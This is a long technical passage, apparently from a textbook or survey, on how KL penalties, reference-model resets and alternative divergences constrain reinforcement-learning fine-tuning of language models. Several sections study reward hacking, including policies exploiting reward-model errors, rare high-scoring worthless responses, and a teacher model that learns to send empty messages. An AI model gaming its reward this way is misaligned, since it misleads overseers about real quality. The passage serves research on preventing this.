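Some targets are impossible to reach. In the earlier example with three possible responses, even a policy that always writes C has a KL of only 3.00 nats. With a target of 6, β would shrink by 2% at every update and end a full run at about 10⁻¹⁸. This is the correct solution to the budget problem, since β should be zero when the policy cannot reach the limit. But if the policy later found a way to earn reward by drifting much further, β would be far too small to matter and would take about as long to recover as it had taken to fall. A lower bound on β prevents this.

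A faulty penalty can make an adaptive β grow without limit. The controller works only if raising β lowers the KL, which is not true of every estimator. With k1 in the loss, a larger β only adds noise, and with k3 in the reward, it can drive the policy further from the reference model. A fixed β would not amplify the error in this way.

Random noise in the KL estimate does less harm. Suppose the log ratio varies between responses with a standard deviation of 6 nats. The average over 1,024 responses then has a standard error of 0.19 nats, or 3% of a 6-nat target. With 16 responses, the standard error is 1.5 nats, or 25% of the target, so noise alone often brings the error to its limit. Clipping limits each mistaken change to 2%, and errors in opposite directions mostly cancel.

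A KL estimate that stays negative over many large batches is more serious, because the true divergence cannot be negative. The usual cause is a mismatch between the distribution that produced the text and the one that the program uses to compute log-probabilities, for example because it left out the sampling temperature. If the text comes from a distribution μ, the average log ratio is

KL(μ, π_ref) − KL(μ, π),

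which is negative whenever the reference model fits the text better than the policy does. The controller can't distinguish this from a policy that has hardly moved. At a reading of −3 nats the error is −0.2, just as it is at zero, so the bug gradually switches the penalty off.

Even when KL is measured correctly, a fixed target per response becomes stricter as responses get longer, because the KL for a response is a sum over its tokens. A target of 6 nats allows 0.25 nats per token in a 24-token response but only 0.025 in a 240-token response. If the policy learns to write longer responses, the controller raises β and pulls it back toward the reference model, even though its behaviour at each token may not have changed. This matters for reasoning models, whose responses often get longer during training. A per-token target avoids this problem, but the policy can then halve its average KL by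 doubling the length of its responses with text on which its predictions match the reference model's.

### PPO's own adaptive penalty

The KL penalty in the original PPO paper, which measures distance from π_old, is also adaptive. Schulman and colleagues maximise the average of w·A − β KL(π_old, π), measure the KL after the update, and then apply a simple rule:

- If the KL is below the target divided by 1.5, they halve β.
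- If it is above the target times 1.5, they double β.

In the PPO experiments, the KL of an update was occasionally far from the target, but this was rare and β adjusted quickly. Doubling or halving β works there because the KL from π_old starts again at zero with every batch, so the next update shows the full effect of the new β. The KL from π_ref, however, builds up over the whole run. If it took 100 updates to come back into range, doubling β after each one would multiply it by about 10³⁰.

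Most of the recent experiments described earlier used a fixed β, but both kinds of adaptive rule were still in use in 2026. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), which proposes a replacement for PPO's clipping, uses the doubling rule with a target of 0.02 and keeps β between 0.01 and 5. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes a version of PPO that changes β by a dual gradient step, which in its usual form adds an amount proportional to KL minus the target. *PowerGenie* (2026), which designs power-converter circuits, measures KL from a frozen supervised model and multiplies β by exp(α(KL − target)), where α controls how fast β changes. This rule does not divide by the target or clip the error, so at α = 0.1, a KL 6 nats above the target would raise β by 82% in one update.

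| Source | KL measured from | Largest change in β per update | Bounds on β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reference model | 2% | None |
| *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* | Initial model | 4% | None |
| *PowerGenie* | Frozen supervised model | Depends on the excess KL | Upper and lower |
| Schulman and colleagues | Previous policy | Factor of 2 | None |
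| *Beyond Importance Sampling* | Previous policy | Factor of 2 | 0.01 to 5 |

Like clipping, a limit on each step does not limit the total drift. KL grows roughly with the square of the change in the weights, so a hundred steps of 0.02 nats in the same direction can produce a total KL of about 200 nats.

### Penalties that vary by token or prompt

All these rules apply one β to every token. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, argue that the penalty should be weaker where the reference model is unsure, since those are the places where the policy most needs to try something else. They multiply each token's penalty by

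weight = [(H_max − H)/H_max]^m,

where H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities, H_max is the entropy if every token were equally likely, and m is an exponent. The quantity in brackets measures certainty. It is 1 when the reference model is sure of the next token and 0 when it has no preference.

They tested this on addition. An 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model learned to add numbers of up to 7 digits, writing out each step. It was right 98.9% of the time on pairs of 7-digit numbers but only 48.8% on pairs of 8-digit numbers. They then trained it on 8-digit addition with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

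Most failures came from a few critical tokens, where the model treated a number as shorter than it was. For example, it closed a bracket after the seventh digit instead of writing a comma and copying the eighth. The reference model's certainty was on average 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere. With m set to 150, a certainty of 0.999 gives a weight of 0.86, and a certainty of 0.87 gives a weight of about one in a billion. The weighting therefore removes the penalty at critical tokens and keeps most of it elsewhere.

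With the weighted penalty, the model learned to choose the right critical tokens and kept doing so, whereas with the ordinary penalty its probabilities often fell back to their starting values. The overall benefit is less clear. The main text reports that the weighted version did significantly better, but the appendix, which averages nine seeds for each exponent, reports a slight improvement for exponents from 10 to 500, with wide error margins. Performance dropped sharply at an exponent of 10,000.

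The ordinary penalty may also have been too strong for this task. Its coefficient was 5, while the maximum reward was 1. If one critical token decides whether the answer is right, and the reference model gets that token right half the time, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by e^(1/5), or 1.22. This raises the probability of success only to 55%. A coefficient of 0.2 on every token would raise it to 99.3%. Vassoyan and colleagues do not report a run with a smaller uniform penalty, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of weighting the penalty from the benefit of weakening it.

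The method would need different settings for ordinary prose, where a model is often unsure simply because many continuations are acceptable. With GPT-2's full vocabulary, an entropy of 3 nats gives a certainty of 0.72, and raising that to the power of 150 leaves almost no penalty. The weighting also doesn't help where the reference model is confidently wrong, as Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge.

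β can also vary between training examples. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for DPO, a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. To choose β for an example, it estimates how the policy would behave if β were slightly higher or lower. The formula for the optimal policy makes this possible without further training, because the optimum at β/λ is proportional to

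π_ref × (π\*/π_ref)^λ,

where π\* is the optimum at β. The trained policy stands in for π\*, so the program needs only the outputs of the two models it already has.

### Resetting the reference model

With a fixed reference model, a long run eventually stops making progress. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that the policy changes less and less. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that progress stalls after a few hundred steps in standard training on verifiable rewards. This is expected, because the gradients of the reward and the penalty balance each other near the objective's optimal policy.

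To get past this point, *Scaling Up RL* periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. It also restarts the optimiser, whose running averages still reflect the old penalty. The survey describes the same procedure in ProRL, a method for prolonged training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has also used resets.

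A reset sets the penalty to zero without undoing any of the drift. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the first stage gives a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). This policy becomes the new reference, so the second stage multiplies by exp(r/β) again, and after k stages the policy is

π_k ∝ π_ref exp(k r/β).

This is the optimum for a penalty of β/k with the original reference model. The table follows the three-response example at β = 1.

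| Stage | Average score | Probability of C | KL from the current reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 0.986 | 0.08 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 2.98 |

By the fourth stage the policy writes C almost every time, just as it would with β = 0.25 and no resets. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each stage but not where it ends up. The KL from the current reference model, which a program would normally report, falls from 0.68 to 0.01 while the distance from the original model more than quadruples. Anyone who uses the KL as a warning sign therefore needs to keep the original model and measure the distance from it as well.

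### Resets compared with a smaller β

Although k resets lead to the same optimum as starting with β divided by k, Huang, Jiang and colleagues argue that the route matters. They measure a policy's coverage by the average number of samples needed to get one of the best responses, so a lower number is better. They construct a problem with a single prompt in which the starting model needs at most six samples. Plain policy-gradient training with a fixed reference model raises the average reward at every step, but at first it also makes the best response exponentially rare. This is similar to what happened in the example from Shang and colleagues, where the common, mediocre response crowded out the best one. The policy then needs exponentially many steps to recover.

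The KL penalty does not prevent this in their example. To let the policy end up close to the maximum reward, β has to be small, and a small β pulls the policy back only after the best response has become very rare. With resets, β can stay large, so each stage is a short and easy step. If every stage reaches its optimum, the shortfall from the maximum reward after t stages is at most

β log C / t,

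where C is the starting model's coverage. In the three-response example C is 20, so the bound after four stages is 0.75, and the actual shortfall is 0.004. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also prove that approximate stages are enough, and that the number of gradient steps in their constructed problem then grows only polynomially with the required precision. The full guarantee covers a simplified policy that adjusts weights on fixed features, with a reward that is linear in those features. It shows that resets can help, not how much they help a real language model.

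*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts. A strong reward model replaced human judges in labelling the training comparisons and in measuring how often the policy's summaries beat the human-written ones.

| Policy | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
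|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they also tried a range of values of β with a fixed reference model, and none did as well as the resets, so a weaker effective penalty does not fully explain the benefit. They propose that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward and where the reward model tends to be more accurate. In the Pythia 1B run, the size of the gradient rose sharply after each reset and fell once the reward had levelled off. The reward model's error on the policy's own responses fell along with the gradient. They therefore reset at fixed intervals long enough to include this later phase, whereas ProRL reset when the reward stagnated.

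The gains did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, a broader set of instructions. For Qwen models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, win rates were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues also note that resets take many more gradient steps. Resets can help on some tasks, but these results don't justify making them a default.

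### A moving average as the reference

Instead of replacing the reference model at intervals, a program can move it a little at a time. Zhang and Ba set each of its weights to

η × (old reference weight) + (1 − η) × (policy weight),

with η = 0.99, and repeat this every 10 training steps. The reference model is then an exponential moving average of past policies. It takes no more memory than a frozen reference, because it overwrites the copy that the program already stores. If the policy's weights move at a steady rate, the average eventually trails them by about 1,000 steps. It starts slowly: after 500 steps, the original weights still make up 61% of it.

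A simplified version of the analysis by Zhang and Ba shows how this differs from a fixed reference. Consider one direction in the space of weights and let δ be the policy's distance from the reference. For small distances the KL is about cδ²/2, where c is a constant. If g is the push from the reward and α is the learning rate, each step moves the policy by

α(g − βcδ).

With a fixed reference, δ grows until βcδ equals g, and the policy stops at a distance of g/(βc). With a moving average updated at every step, the gap instead settles at

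δ = αg / (1 − η + αβc),

and from then on the policy and the reference move together, by (1 − η)δ per step. If αβc is 0.09 and η is 0.99, this is one tenth of the speed without a penalty. A larger β slows the policy further but never stops it while the reward keeps pushing in the same direction. The penalty has become a speed limit.

The analysis also sets an upper limit on β. The gap settles only if αβc is below 1 + η for the direction in which the KL rises fastest. When αβc is between η and 1 + η, the policy swings back and forth past its reference before settling, and above 1 + η the swings grow.

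In the search-engine experiment from the section on estimators, replacing the fixed reference with a moving average raised GRPO's average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8% with the KL estimator unchanged. On mathematics, Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and improved its score on all six test sets. The average rose from 50.3% to 52.8%, and the score on the competition problems in OlympiadBench rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. Zhang and Ba attribute the OlympiadBench gain to the moving average in their discussion of results, but to the moving average and the top-k estimator together in the abstract, so the search experiment better isolates the moving average's effect. The share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts also rose, which suggests that the policy had not simply narrowed to its most likely solutions. Zhang and Ba still needed a small positive β to keep training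 from collapsing when they updated all the model's weights.

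## How far the penalty protects against a faulty reward model

The usual reason for the KL penalty is that the reward model makes mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, introduces the penalty by warning that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Like Ziegler's team, Stiennon and colleagues wanted it to keep the policy near the reward model's training text. Written out, the argument is:

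1. The reward model is accurate on text that the reference model typically writes.
2. A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model writes similar text.
3. A high average score for such a policy therefore means that its responses are good.

The claim about accuracy is weaker than it sounds, because accuracy is an average and training looks for exceptions. The responses with the highest scores include many that the reward model has overrated. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. The expected gain in quality is then

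gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is noise, even if the policy produces only familiar text. Quality still rises with the score in this model, but in real training quality can fall as the score rises.

Stiennon and colleagues saw such a fall in 2020 when they optimised policies against one reward model to different degrees and asked people to judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse. Eventually, people tended to prefer the summaries with lower reward-model scores.

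### A reward model in place of people

Tracing this decline in detail would take a great many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the labellers:

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" model and treated its score as the truth.
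2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing.
3. They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n sampling, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

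The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters, and most PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the KL divergence simply measured how far training had moved the policy. Writing d for the square root of that divergence, the researchers found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

PPO: d(a − b log d)

Here a controls the early rise and b the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4 for PPO, the gain is 1.52 at 5 nats, peaks at 1.79 at 20 nats and is back to zero by 148 nats. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the PPO formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

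The best-of-n formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats.

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to improve the policy by the same amount, and also to make it worse by the same amount. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

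Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. For PPO, a stayed about the same at every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the illustration, lowering b only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.35, moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24.

More data helped too, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas one pass through 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

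Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

### What the penalty itself contributed

Gao and colleagues then varied β, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the gold score was the same for every β. A larger β only made the KL level off sooner, so its effect on quality was like stopping the run early. A larger β did raise the proxy score at a given KL, so the penalty widened the gap between apparent and true reward.

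The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. Among all policies with the same KL, the optimal one has the highest average score, and that score includes the reward model's errors. The penalty limits how much the policy is optimised for the score, but it does not distinguish the accurate part of the score from the errors.

Stopping early still protects against a faulty reward model, provided that β stops the policy before the peak. Neither the proxy score nor the KL shows where that peak is, so someone has to check the responses independently. The researchers had some evidence that the result was particularly sensitive to training settings, and they tested only one size of policy and proxy. The result is a reason to doubt that the penalty does more than early stopping, but it doesn't prove that the penalty never can.

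### Extensions and revisions

The same curve appears in methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods and measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The PPO formula fit the relation between KL and win rate with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers cannot fully explain it.

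Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that includes it. They assume that the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, the gain in quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

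where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL part is the limit from the earlier discussion of bell-curve scores. The data part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log n) above average. With M = 300,000 and p = 1/1,000, the data part runs out at 6.4 nats. Ten times as much data would raise that by only 2.3 nats.

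This theory explains why gains stop but not why quality falls. To show that the limit can nearly be reached, the researchers use an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected quality, given the comparisons. With this proxy, a higher average score always means higher average quality, so extra KL does not reduce quality. Quality falls only if the reward model is more confident than its data justify.

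Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiment selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so PPO might need a different budget.

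In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing using online DPO. Language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters judged pairs of stories from the policy being trained, and a 32-billion-parameter gold model rated the results. The ratings are Elo scores, computed from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons.

In these experiments, weakening the penalty by reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, although the trend was not perfectly steady. The KL values recorded at those peaks were only 0.06 and 0.89, and they are approximate because earlier processing had smoothed them. The policies may have stayed in the range where the gold rating still rises with KL, so a strong penalty limits improvement and there is little decline to prevent.

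Other runs did decline. With β at 0.02, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a judge that reasons before its verdict reached 803 and then fell to 501. A policy trained by an untrained version of the same judge finished higher, at 542. The penalty was in force throughout, so a β that looks reasonable may not prevent a decline. Under reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked earliest, after about 130 steps, compared with 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

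A gold model can have faults of its own. In one setting with high gold ratings, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger model to compare policies that had learned from judges with and without reasoning. The gold model clearly favoured the policies that had learned from judges without reasoning, but the second model preferred their stories in only 42 of 80 cases. All gold-model experiments are limited because they measure how well a proxy agrees with another reward model, and both may differ from human preferences in the same way.

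### Huge scores on rare responses

The argument also depends on a small KL divergence keeping the policy's text similar to the reference model's. But KL divergence averages a logarithm, so a policy can make a very rare response thousands of times more likely with little increase in the KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case where the reward model gives some rare responses enormous scores.

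Suppose the reference model writes a certain worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000. All other scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If a policy writes the worthless response 1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference model, its average score rises by 10. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.08 nats.

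At β = 0.1 the penalty is less than 0.01. If the scores had been normally distributed throughout, a KL divergence of 0.08 nats could have raised the average score by only 0.4.

This policy does little harm, since 99% of its responses are as good as before, but its average score is much higher without any real improvement. With a fixed β of 0.1, further training would make the worthless response more frequent. The optimal policy writes it every time, because the penalty is only 1.4 against a score of 1,000. With a KL target of 6 nats, as in some of Ziegler's experiments, the best-scoring policy would write it about 48% of the time and have almost no KL left for real improvements.

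Whether this can happen without limit depends on the tail of the score distribution, which is how quickly the probability of a score above x shrinks as x grows. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, this probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, for example e^(−x). In a heavy-tailed distribution it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/x³. The table gives the KL divergence that results from raising the average score by at least 10 points by writing very high-scoring responses more often.

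| Scores made more common | How often the policy reaches them | KL cost if the tail is 1/x³ | KL cost if the tail is e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10% of the time | 1.06 nats | 9.67 nats |
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.94 nats |
| Above 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 9.99 nats |

With the heavy tail, a policy can make the same gain in average score with less KL divergence by favouring rarer, more extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that score within that limit. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy ends up no better than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

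They also prove that if error and quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then reducing β raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit.

They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. The smaller model's scores on random tokens did too, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored only 2.24 and was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average score by 0.026.

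Judging by this search, catastrophic Goodhart was therefore not a practical danger for these two models. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences, and neither model is recent. The researchers expect that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed, as many real quantities are, and suggest a bounded or light-tailed reward as a safeguard. In the example, capping scores at 5 would cut the gain from writing the worthless response 1% of the time from 10 to 0.05. Capping has a drawback where extreme outcomes matter, since a stock-trading system trained this way would ignore very large losses.

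The measurements suggest that reward errors are light-tailed, which doesn't explain why the gold scores fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent of quality, so text with a large error in its favour also tended to be bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

The paper's own example shows how dependence between error and quality can do damage. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except on mediocre responses, with quality between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors. The paper gives 0 as the limit of average quality as one selects for higher scores. The limit should be 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest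 errors to reach a given score, but in either case the selection does not find the excellent responses.

### A reference model that only imitates people

Even if the policy stays close to the reference model, the reference model may be a poor guide to what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference model that has learned to imitate trusted people.

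A policy can be close to a good imitation of people without being close to the people themselves. Suppose the people never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still an excellent fit to human behaviour, with a KL divergence from the people to the imitator of 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL of zero from it, but the KL from the policy to the people is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action that they never take.

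The researchers argue that this gap is widest in new situations:

1. A careful imitator in a situation it has never seen must leave some probability for actions that the people would not take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to have short descriptions, such as "do whatever raises this number".
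4. An imitator that favours simple explanations gives simple behaviour more of the leftover probability.

Their theorem assumes an ideal imitator that gives every computable explanation of the data a weight that halves with each extra bit of program length. One such explanation is that people behave as usual until event E happens, then maximise reward. If E has never happened, the data fit this explanation as well as the ordinary one, that people always behave as usual. If the extra clause adds 20 bits to the program, the explanation has about one millionth of the ordinary one's weight, and a policy that follows it indefinitely has a total KL divergence of about 14 nats from the imitator.

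The bound does not depend on how safe the imitated people are. More data for the imitator affects the bound only by making the simplest events yet to occur more complex, and the researchers prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions that near-maximal reward is undesirable, that the policy is capable enough to find out how to get it, and that a suitably simple new event occurs. No language model is an ideal imitator either. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model from 2023.

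The researchers used PPO to train a teacher model, rewarding it whenever a classifier rated a student model's reply as positive in tone. Mixtral, without further training, served as both the student and the teacher's reference model. The researchers could not find a fixed β that worked. Either the penalty failed to restrain the policy once it found a rewarding strategy, or the policy never started learning. They instead built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

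With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, and the classifier gave each one a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty messages, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further ones, so continuing to send them added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time.

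A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral had learned from. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

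In longer conversations, the same total budget meant less KL per token, but silence was as common as in shorter ones with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. A low KL per token is therefore poor evidence that a policy behaves normally. The experiment supports the claims about leftover probability and simple behaviour, but it does not show that high-reward policies are simple in general. The reward also came from a sentiment classifier rather than a model trained on human preferences.

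Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It would keep a set of plausible imitators and give each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one imitator gives an action 10% and another gives it one in a million, the action gets one in a million. The probabilities then add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the system asks a person for help. As long as the set includes an accurate model of the people being imitated, a policy within a given KL of the cautious reference is also within that KL of those people. Nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. The researchers think an ensemble of models might be a step towards it, but where catastrophic outcomes are possible, they would not rely on one without strong evidence that its members cover the relevant possibilities.

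### Chi-squared in place of KL

Several other proposals keep an ordinary reference model and change how the penalty measures distance from it. Laidlaw and colleagues, and Audrey Huang and colleagues in a method called χPO, use the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π, π_ref) = Σ π²/π_ref − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the policy's samples, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Large increases in a rare response's probability therefore increase chi-squared far more than KL. In the example with the worthless response, raising its probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty is 10, which cancels the whole gain in score.

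The optimal policy changes accordingly. Under chi-squared, it multiplies a response's probability by

(r − λ)/(2β),

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and responses scoring below λ get zero. The multiplier grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. At β = 0.1, if the other scores follow a bell curve, the worthless response ends up with a probability of about 0.5%. Under the KL penalty it was practically certain.

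Chi-squared divergence also provides the step missing from the protective argument. If the reward model's error has variance V over the reference model's responses, the average error under the policy can differ from the average under the reference by at most √(χ² × V). In the example, V is about 1 and χ² is about 100, so the limit is about 10, which matches the actual error in the average. Small errors on the reference model's text therefore guarantee a small average error under the policy if the chi-squared divergence is also small, even with heavy tails, but not if only the KL divergence is small.

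The chi-squared penalty discourages a rare excellent response as strongly as a rare faulty one. At β = 0.1, it gives zero probability to every response that scores below about 0.5, which is some 69% of what the reference model writes in this example. Chi-squared is also hard to estimate from samples, because a few responses can dominate a batch. A response that is 6 nats more likely than before contributes a ratio of 403. The mathematical guarantee does not by itself show that chi-squared trains better language models.

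According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective, and proposed comparing the states that the policies reach instead. Kwa and colleagues reply that a KL penalty on states also fails when the tails are heavy. For text, the choice of divergence matters more than the choice between actions and states, which differ little because each state contains every token so far.

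### Better reward models during training

An ensemble of several reward models can combine their scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average. If five models score a rare response 1,000, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.4, the plain average is 200, but the lowest score is −0.4. With the lowest score as the reward, fine-tuning doesn't favour that response unless all five models overrate it.

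Subtracting for uncertainty also has theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the reward model that best fits the data can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds if the data cover the relevant responses well enough. They also credit ensembles with reducing overoptimisation. One study they cite is Eisenstein and colleagues' *Helping or Herding? Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking*. Ensembles are probably limited because models trained on the same comparisons learn the same mistakes. If labellers tend to prefer long answers, every model in the ensemble will tend to score long answers higher, and their agreement will be mistaken for certainty.

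A larger reward model is a simpler remedy. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges that give their verdict without reasoning. The policy's peak rating was 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge and 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Judges that reason first improved less consistently with size.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses, as described earlier, deals with the problem more directly. Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to predict the benefit. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the gold score should rise by an extra

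b × d × log k.

In the earlier illustration with a = 1 and b = 0.4, a run that reaches 100 nats with one reward model gains 0.79. With four reward models used in turn, the formula predicts 6.3. That is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every new reward model is as useful as the first and that the square roots of the KL add up from stage to stage. It also predicts that gains grow without limit as stages are added, so it must fail when the stages are short, as the researchers recognise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

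## The case for dropping the penalty, and the replies

When a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward model to exploit, and many developers of reasoning models have concluded that they don't need the KL penalty. DeepSeek kept the penalty when it trained R1, its 2025 reasoning model, with GRPO. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed it, and *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long responses, followed DAPO in removing it.

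The case for setting β to zero has four premises:

1. A verifiable reward has no learned errors.
2. Long reasoning takes the policy far from its starting point anyway.
3. The reference model costs memory and time.
4. Training on the policy's own samples already limits drift.

### Checkers and their errors

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty is usually meant to keep the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate. Their reward instead comes from a rule that compares each answer with the known solution. This rule is just as accurate on unfamiliar text, so they set β to zero. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Dr. GRPO, their variant of GRPO, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight GPUs. Training can evidently succeed without a penalty, but this result doesn't establish whether a penalty would have helped.

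The premise depends on checking answers almost perfectly, so researchers choose problems that make this possible. The DAPO team rewrote its problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new answer is a + b + c. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their rule could not score them reliably. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, since their early experiments suggested that more complicated rewards leave room for gaming.

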